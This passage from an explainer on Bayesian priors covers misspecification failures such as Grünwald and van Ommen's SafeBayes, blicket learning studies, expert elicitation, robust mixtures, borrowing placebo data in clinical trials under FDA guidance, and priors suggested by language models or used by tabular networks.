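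A vague prior can cause a similar failure. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied outcomes that depend in some unknown way on an unlimited list of yes/no traits. Their prior mixes models that use the first trait, the first two, the first three and so on. The estimates converge on the truth whatever the relationship is if each model has a standard bell-curve prior, but usually don't if each has a flat prior.

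These failures are avoidable. Later theorems guarantee convergence to the true distribution if the prior gives enough probability to distributions close to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence and not too much to very jagged ones. But a designer can't check the first condition directly without knowing the true distribution.

### A regression experiment

Those examples at least include the truth in the hypothesis space. In misspecified problems it is missing, and the usual expectation is that the posterior will settle on the closest hypothesis available. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the shorter published version of their 2014 report, show that this can fail even in ordinary curve fitting. In their simplest experiment, a computer generates each data point as follows:

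1. Flip a fair coin.
2. If it lands heads, choose x at random between −1 and 1, and let y be random noise around 0.
3. If it lands tails, record the point x = 0, y = 0, with no noise.

The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and averages over them by Bayes' rule. The best curve, the flat line y = 0, is in the hypothesis space and has substantial prior probability. The learner's only false assumption is that the noise is equally large everywhere.

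After 100 points, the learner's average curve bent to follow the noise. Given only the noisy points, the learner predicted very well, so the other 50 or so points, which lie exactly on the correct line, had made its predictions worse.

The main experiment had 50 possible inputs, of which only four affected the outcome, and again half the points had no noise. As data came in, the posterior moved to models with more and more irrelevant inputs. The learner predicted badly and overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data to do so when there were 100 possible inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with unlimited inputs it would never recover, although their experiments cannot prove this. When the noise really was the same everywhere, standard updating worked very well, and adding irrelevant inputs did no harm.

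More data was slow to help because Bayes' rule gives more weight to hypotheses that make the data more probable, and here the learner could make the data probable without finding the right line. A mixture of many complicated curves gives a narrow range of forecasts at x = 0, where all the curves have to fit the noiseless points, and a wide range elsewhere. The mixture matches the real pattern of noise, which no single hypothesis can match.

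The averaged forecast can have a large advantage over the best single hypothesis. In the main experiment, the best hypothesis assumes a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere, while the true variance is 1/20 at half the points and zero at the others. A forecast with the right spread at the noisy points and half the best hypothesis's standard deviation at the noiseless ones would make each pair of points, one of each kind, about 2.3 times as probable as the best hypothesis does. In one run, the learner's averaged forecast was far ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 points. Under the learner's own prior, the chance of such a large lead was less than one in ten trillion.

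Averaging cannot mislead the learner that considers only coins with rates up to 50%. The average of any two such rates is also in that range, so the mixture never beats the best single hypothesis, and the learner settles on 50%. Grünwald and van Ommen call such cases benign misspecification.

They admit that they chose their data "evilly", and the effect was weaker when the easy points had a little noise. But they cite a preliminary study by De Heide in which standard Bayesian regression also overfitted daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London. Changing the prior rarely helped. One recommended prior worked well when half the points were easy but failed badly when the share was slightly higher. Several non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model also had severe problems. It worked much better to give the data less weight than Bayes' rule does.

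Reducing the weight of the data also helped in one experiment where the model was correct and only the prior was wrong. The prior's variance was 1,000 times that of the true coefficients. When the researchers drew the true coefficients from the prior, standard updating was at least as good as any alternative, as theory predicts. They think priors this wide are not unusual, because a common recommendation is to choose a prior that covers a large range of values.

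### Prior errors and likelihood errors

A Bayesian model can be wrong about the likelihood as well as the prior, and one set of simulations compared the two kinds of error. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues, 2025) used TabPFN, the network trained on invented tables, to infer which settings of a scientific simulation could have produced an observation. The user draws settings from a prior, runs the simulation with each, and puts the settings and results into a table. TabPFN takes the table as examples and outputs a posterior for the settings behind the real observation. The table therefore reflects both the user's prior and the simulation's likelihood, and either can be wrong.

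The unknown settings in the test were the two coordinates of a point, and the data were noisy observations of that point. The researchers made the prior wrong by shifting its center and changing its width, and made the likelihood wrong by changing the amount of noise and mixing in noise of a different shape. Each table had only 100 simulations. They then used a classifier to try to tell samples of the resulting posterior from samples of the correct one.

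Errors in the prior and errors in the assumed noise both made TabPFN's posterior worse, and errors in the prior did more damage. The same was true of a standard method that trains a new network on the simulations, though TabPFN stayed accurate over a wider range of errors. The ranking depends partly on how large the researchers made each kind of error, since a shift in the center of a prior and a change in the shape of the noise have no common scale. It also depends on the amount of data, because the prior has less influence as observations accumulate. If the prior and the noise have equal variance, moving the prior's center by 2 units moves the estimate by 1 unit after one observation, but by only 0.02 after 100.

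### When children learn better than adults

People have strong priors too, and experience can make it harder to learn something unusual. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) tested this with machines that light up and play music when certain objects, called "blickets", are on them. Most people expect any one blicket to be enough, but some of the machines needed two at once.

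Participants first watched events that showed whether their machine needed one blicket or two to activate. They then saw three new objects, D, E and F. D was tried alone three times and never activated the machine, and E alone did not activate it either. D and F together activated it twice, and all three together activated it once. If one blicket is enough, F is a blicket and D is not, but if the machine needs two, both are blickets.

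In the second experiment, with 74 children aged about four to six and 82 undergraduates, these shares called D a blicket:

| Earlier events showed that | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One blicket is enough | 32% | 11% |
| The machine needs two | 92% | 25% |

Adults might have understood the machine but used the word "blicket" differently, so the researchers also asked everyone which objects would turn it on. After seeing a machine that needed two blickets, 21 of 25 children chose several objects, while 18 of 28 adults chose only one. Another 27 adults saw the same pattern with flowers that made a toy bear sneeze, and none identified the flower that corresponded to D.

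When one blicket was enough, adults did about as well as children, so the adults' prior hurt their performance mainly on the unusual machine. Lucas and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to the answers, with a prior over how many blickets a machine needs. The prior that best matched the children's answers had a variance of 1.9, compared with 0.05 for the adults'. Children may instead have priors similar to adults' but accept unlikely hypotheses more readily as they search. The researchers could not rule this out, because the two explanations predict almost the same answers in these tasks.

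A newer study suggests that a strong prior is only part of the adults' problem. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let 102 adults choose their own tests on a similar machine with four objects. Another 102 each watched the tests that one of the first group had chosen. A third group proposed tests, but then saw the results of someone else's. When the machine needed all of its active objects at once, the results were:

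| Group | Identified the exact objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched someone else's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw the results of others | 12% | 57% |

A participant who guessed the rule would be right half the time. The question also named both rules, so participants did not have to think of the unusual one themselves.

The people who watched saw the same evidence as those who chose. The machine responds the same way whoever picks the objects, so two Bayesian learners with the same prior would reach the same posterior. All the participants were aged 22 to 35 and recruited through the same website, so there is no obvious reason for the groups' priors to differ. The gap between the groups therefore more likely comes from how well people used the evidence, such as whether they thought of the right hypothesis in time to notice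 what a test showed about it.

People who chose their own tests still found the unusual rule harder than the ordinary one, where one object was enough. They averaged 9.6 tests with the unusual rule, compared with 6.4, and 34 of 51 got both the objects and the rule right, compared with 48 of 51 with the ordinary one. Language models from 2025 also did worse with the unusual rule. GPT-5 was fully correct in 22 of 24 trials, compared with all 24 with the ordinary rule, and DeepSeek's reasoning model was fully correct in 8, compared with 24. Those models are now old, and the comparison doesn't show whether their prior or their choice of tests caused the errors.

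### Too little data to notice

A learner can test its prior by checking whether the data would be surprising if the prior were right. The learner that guesses 30% for the 80% coin will typically see four heads in its first five tosses. Under its prior, four or more heads has a probability of about 6%, so the result is only mildly suspicious, even though the prior has more than tripled the error of its estimate. After 40 heads in 50 tosses, the probability of a result at least that high is about 1 in 700, which is strong evidence that something is wrong, but by then the estimate has already risen to 72%.

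Five tosses often can't distinguish this bad prior from a good one of the same strength, centered on the true rate of 80%. About a quarter of the time, the tosses either favor the bad prior or favor the good one by less than 1.3 to 1.

A learner cannot detect some errors in its prior from a single example. The handwriting program of Lake and colleagues made more than three times as many mistakes when its prior overestimated how much drawings of the same character vary. One image of a new character contains no evidence about how much other drawings of it will differ, so the program could not have detected this error from its example. A prior has the most influence when there is too little data to reveal its errors. Once there is enough data, the learner needs the prior much less.

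## Choosing, checking and weakening a prior

A learner often has too little data to discover that its prior is wrong, so statisticians check the prior for mistakes before the data arrive. They also try to limit the effect of any mistakes they miss.

### Turning an expert's knowledge into a prior

*Elicitation* means questioning experts and turning their answers into a probability distribution. Few doctors could name the parameters of a Beta distribution, so a statistician asks about bets. Suppose a doctor thinks the share of patients who recover without treatment is equally likely to be above or below 29%, and would bet at even odds that it lies between 20% and 39%. Beta(3, 7), which has a mean of 30% and a strength of 10 patients, fits these answers closely.

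The statistician then simulates data from the prior. Under Beta(3, 7), nobody recovers in 23% of simulated groups of five patients, and at least four recover in 6%. The doctor can compare these figures with her experience more easily than she can judge a curve. If four recoveries in five would astonish her, the prior is too wide and she should revise her answers. The same check would show the problem with the bell-curve prior on log odds, which makes most coins land almost always the same way.

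After the data are collected, the statistician checks whether they conflict with the prior. Under a Beta(3, 7) prior, five recoveries in five patients have a probability of only 1%.

A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors:

| Prior | Estimate if 2 of 5 recover | Estimate if 5 of 5 recover |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 7) | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Beta(1.5, 3.5), half as strong | 0.35 | 0.65 |
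| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 0.43 | 0.86 |

After five recoveries, the answer depends heavily on the prior. The table reveals this but can't tell the doctor which prior to use.

### A prior that can give way

A *robust mixture* lets the data decide how much the expert's prior counts. Suppose the statistician puts a weight of 0.8 on Beta(3, 7) and 0.2 on Beta(1, 1). The 0.2 is the probability that the doctor's experience doesn't apply to these patients. Each part updates in the usual way, and Bayes' rule also adjusts the weights, according to how well each part predicted the data. After five recoveries in five patients:

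| Part | Weight before | Probability of the data | Weight after | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 7) | 0.80 | 0.0105 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.1667 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The combined estimate is 0.20 × 0.53 + 0.80 × 0.86 ≈ 0.79, much closer to the data than the 0.53 from Beta(3, 7) alone. If only two of the five recover, the informed part's weight rises to 0.86 and the combined estimate is 0.35, almost the same as the 0.33 from Beta(3, 7) alone.

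If recovery rates follow the doctor's Beta(3, 7) prior, that prior is worth ten patients, while the mixture is worth only about 8.3 when the new group has five patients. Most of the loss comes from the few groups in which four or five patients recover by luck, because the mixture then shifts weight away from the correct prior. If the true rate is 80%, the mixture roughly halves the mean squared error of the doctor's prior, from 0.115 to 0.060, but the raw frequency would do better still, at 0.032.

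Someone also has to choose the starting weight. After five recoveries, a starting weight of 0.5 on the doctor's prior gives an estimate of 0.84, and a starting weight of 0.95 gives 0.68. For quantities with no upper limit, such as a change in blood pressure, the width of the vague part also affects the estimate. If the vague part is extremely wide, the informed part can keep most of its weight even when it is badly wrong, because of the Jeffreys–Lindley effect.

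### Giving the data less weight

A mixture protects against a bad prior, but Grünwald and van Ommen's regression learner had a bad model, which led it to favor a blend of bad curves. Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 makes the learner ignore the data. With a coin, an η of 0.5 makes each toss count as half a toss. Their method, SafeBayes, uses the data to choose η:

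1. List some candidate values, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.
2. For each value, go through the data in order, computing the posterior from the points so far.
3. At each step, draw one hypothesis from this posterior and measure its loss on the next point, averaged over all possible draws.
4. Pick the value of η with the lowest total loss.

The third step differs from ordinary Bayesian scoring, which measures the loss of the averaged forecast. Suppose a coin is fair, and the learner is split equally between a hypothesis that gives heads a 90% chance and one that gives it 10%. The averaged forecast is 50%, which is correct, and its loss is 0.69 per toss. A hypothesis drawn at random has an average loss of 1.20 per toss, because both hypotheses are bad. SafeBayes uses this second loss, so it does not reward the learner when the errors of bad hypotheses cancel out in the average.

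SafeBayes helps when the posterior would otherwise settle on such a blend. It can't help a learner that gives the truth zero probability, and it makes a strong, mistaken prior more harmful by keeping the learner closer to it. With an η of 0.5, five recoveries move the mean of Beta(3, 7) only from 0.3 to 0.44. If the model is correct, a fixed η of 0.5 wastes half the data.

### Borrowing patients from earlier trials

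Clinical trials use explicit priors to limit recruitment, because each patient costs money and a patient on placebo goes without the new drug. If several earlier trials gave a placebo to similar patients, a new trial can use their results as a prior and recruit fewer placebo patients.

Simply adding the old patients to the new ones would assume that all the trials had the same underlying response rate. Statisticians usually treat the trials like Goodman's bags of marbles, as related but not identical. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* gives the formula for a single earlier trial that measured a treatment's effect. The prior for the new trial is a bell curve centered on the old estimate, with variance

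2τ² + σ²

Here σ is the standard error of the old estimate and τ is the typical distance of a trial's true effect from the average. τ² counts twice because both trials can differ from the average. If σ is 2 points and τ is 3, the standard deviation is 4.7 points. Making the old trial four times as large reduces this only to 4.4, because extra patients reduce σ but not τ.

Baeten, Baraliakos and colleagues (2013), in *Anti-interleukin-17A monoclonal antibody secukinumab in treatment of ankylosing spondylitis*, used this approach to test a drug for an inflammatory disease of the spine. They took data on 533 relevant patients from eight earlier trials and, after allowing for differences between the trials, derived a Beta(11, 32) prior for the placebo response rate. This prior carries as much information as data from 43 patients. They used a vague prior for the response rate on the drug. The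 placebo prior let them assign only six patients to placebo and 24 to the drug. After six weeks, they counted how many had improved by a standard measure, leaving out one patient because of a dosing error.

| | Secukinumab | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beta(0.5, 1) | Beta(11, 32) |
| Patients who responded | 14 of 23 | 1 of 6 |
| Posterior | Beta(14.5, 10) | Beta(12, 37) |
| Estimated response rate | 59.2% | 24.5% |

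The probability that the drug was better than placebo was 99.8%, above the 95% threshold the team had set in advance. Replacing the borrowed placebo prior with the vague prior used for the drug lowers this to 98.0%, and using Beta(1, 1) for placebo lowers it to 96.4%. The drug would therefore have passed without the 533 patients, because its effect was so large. No prior can correct for the uneven dropout, since three of the six placebo patients and two of the 24 on the drug left before week six and were counted as failures.

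One response among six patients is an ordinary result under Beta(11, 32), so the data and the prior did not conflict. But a group that small was unlikely to reveal a conflict. Four or more responses would have been surprising, with a probability of about 5% under the prior. Even if the true placebo rate had been 45%, six patients would produce that many responses only about a quarter of the time.

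Borrowing made more difference for Rebyota, a product made from donated stool that prevents repeated *C. difficile* infections of the gut. *A Comparison of Currently Available and Investigational Fecal Microbiota Transplant Products* explains that researchers had difficulty recruiting for Rebyota's main trial, so they borrowed data from a similar earlier trial, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended. According to *Controversies in the Prevention and Treatment of Clostridioides difficile Infection in Adults*, treatment succeeded in 71% of patients on Rebyota and 62% on placebo in the main trial alone. With the borrowed data, the estimates were 70% and 58%, and the probability that Rebyota was better was 0.986, above the FDA's threshold of 0.975. A rough calculation from the main trial's figures alone gives a probability of about 0.93, below the threshold. The FDA approved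 Rebyota in 2022.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA set out its general expectations in a nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA issues guidance on use of Bayesian methods to support drug development*, reported its release on January 9. Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still described it as a draft on June 5.

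Under the guidance, companies should fix the prior before the trial and justify it. They should list every source they used, every source they left out and why, and any evidence that the drug might not work. A trial typically counts as a success if the probability that the benefit exceeds some minimum is above a chosen level, and the company has to defend both the minimum and the level.

The company should also simulate the trial under different degrees of conflict between prior and data, including the case where the drug has no effect. It should report the prior's strength as an equivalent number of patients across the whole range of plausible results. After the trial, it should assess how much the data conflicted with the prior and show the results under other priors that borrow more or less information.

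The FDA expects most borrowing to need some discounting. In a trial for children, for example, the adult results might meet the criterion for success on their own, so the drug would pass almost regardless of the children's results. One remedy is a *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power below one. At a power of 0.5, each old patient counts as half a new one. SafeBayes discounts the new data in the same way. The FDA calls the power prior simple, but notes that its discount stays the same however badly the old and new data disagree. Robust mixtures borrow less when the data disagree, but the company has to justify the weights.

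Statisticians disagree about whether borrowing placebo patients from earlier trials makes a new trial more efficient. Borrowing can make a useless drug look good if the new patients would have done better than the old ones anyway. To keep false positives rare however different the two groups are, a trial has to demand stronger evidence. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites a warning by Cuffe that the trial may then be no more likely, or even less likely, to detect a drug that works than one that borrows no patients.

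Viele, in *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, replies that the answer depends on which error rate one wants to control. The standard false-positive rate is the share of useless drugs that pass, but a regulator may care more about the share of passing drugs that are useless, which borrowing can reduce. The FDA partly agrees. It advises against using the standard rate to measure how much a prior borrows, because anyone who borrows has already assumed that the old data are relevant. That is reasonable when the assumption is well supported, but the worst case still matters because a small trial may not reveal that the assumption is false.

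### Default priors in small samples

Researchers without earlier data often accept their software's vague default prior. Smid, McNeish and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian versus frequentist estimation for structural equation models in small sample contexts*, reviewed simulation studies of models that link hidden traits, such as anxiety, to questionnaire answers. They found that with small samples, vague default priors can severely bias estimates, often making them worse than those of non-Bayesian methods, and that only adding real prior information reduced the bias.

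Suppose, for example, that a drug has a side effect that harms 1% of patients, and a researcher estimates the rate from 20 patients with the prior Beta(1, 1). This seemingly neutral prior acts like two extra patients, one of whom was harmed. The estimate averages 5.5%, and its mean squared error is nearly five times that of the raw frequency. The FDA likewise warns that when the data provide little information about a quantity, a vague prior can put weight on values known to be unlikely.

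### Asking a language model

Language models are trained on text about most subjects, so they could supply priors when no expert has time to. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi asked a language model how strongly each feature should affect a prediction, then used the answers as priors for simple linear models. These priors led to substantially lower errors than uninformative ones. For a model that detects urinary infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes, the priors saved more than six months of labeling.

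Riegler and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results in *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian statistics*, which used data on heart disease and the strength of concrete. The language models they tested always got the direction of an effect right, for example that adding water weakens concrete. But the models' moderately informative priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data. A learner could keep the suggested direction but treat it as less certain, as drug companies do with adult data.

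*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. The user describes a problem in ordinary words, and the language model writes many candidate statistical models as programs. The system then runs approximate Bayesian inference on each program and takes a weighted average of the results. Like a robust mixture, this doesn't depend on any single prior being right, and Domke reports sensible predictions. But if all the programs leave out the same important cause, the weighted average will leave it out too.

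The language model may also have been trained on the data, since its pretraining text may well include widely known public datasets or papers about them. The learner would then count the same evidence twice and become too confident.

### Mixing priors for tables

Designers of networks that learn from invented tables also have to choose a prior, and they too can hedge by mixing several. In *MITRA*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) trained a network on tables from six generators. Half of the tables came from random diagrams of cause and effect, and half from five kinds of random decision trees. The researchers looked for generators that worked well alone on real tables, produced varied problems, and produced problems that networks trained on the other generators could not solve.

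They then gave Mitra and two rivals only some of the examples in each real dataset. The scores are ROC-AUC, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Share of the examples | Mitra | TabPFN v2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| 25% | 0.849 | 0.843 | 0.819 |
| 50% | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.844 |
| 100% | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.858 |

By interpolation, Mitra needs roughly 10% to 15% fewer examples than TabPFN v2 to reach the same score. Part of this gain comes from adjusting Mitra's weights to each new dataset, rather than from its prior. Across 137 datasets, Mitra led with an Elo rating of 1136, compared with 1107 for TabPFN v2. Without the weight adjustment, Mitra's rating fell to 1046.

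Adding more priors helped only up to a point. In a separate comparison, the cause-and-effect generator alone scored 1000. Adding one kind of tree raised the score to 1063 and adding a second raised it to 1076, but the full set of six scored 1062. The generator that ranked second on its own added little to the mixture because its tables were too easy for networks trained on the others. Zhang and colleagues kept all six partly because the full mixture did better with few examples.

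These networks also raise doubts about judging a prior by whether its simulated data look realistic. Davies, de Menezes e Silva Filho and Ajmeri (2026), in *Mind the Gap?*, compared the simulated tables used to train TabICL with real ones from the web. By their measure, only about 9% of the real tables had close neighbors among the simulated ones, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. They tried more than 86,000 settings of the generator but still could not make its tables look real. Yet they found no clear sign that TabICL did worse on tables unlike those it had trained on.

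The doctor's prior and TabICL's serve different purposes, which may explain why the check is useful only for the doctor's. Beta(3, 7) is a direct claim about how many patients recover, so unrealistic simulations mean the claim is wrong. A table network mainly has to learn how outcomes depend on the other columns, and it can be trained to do that on columns that look nothing like real ones.
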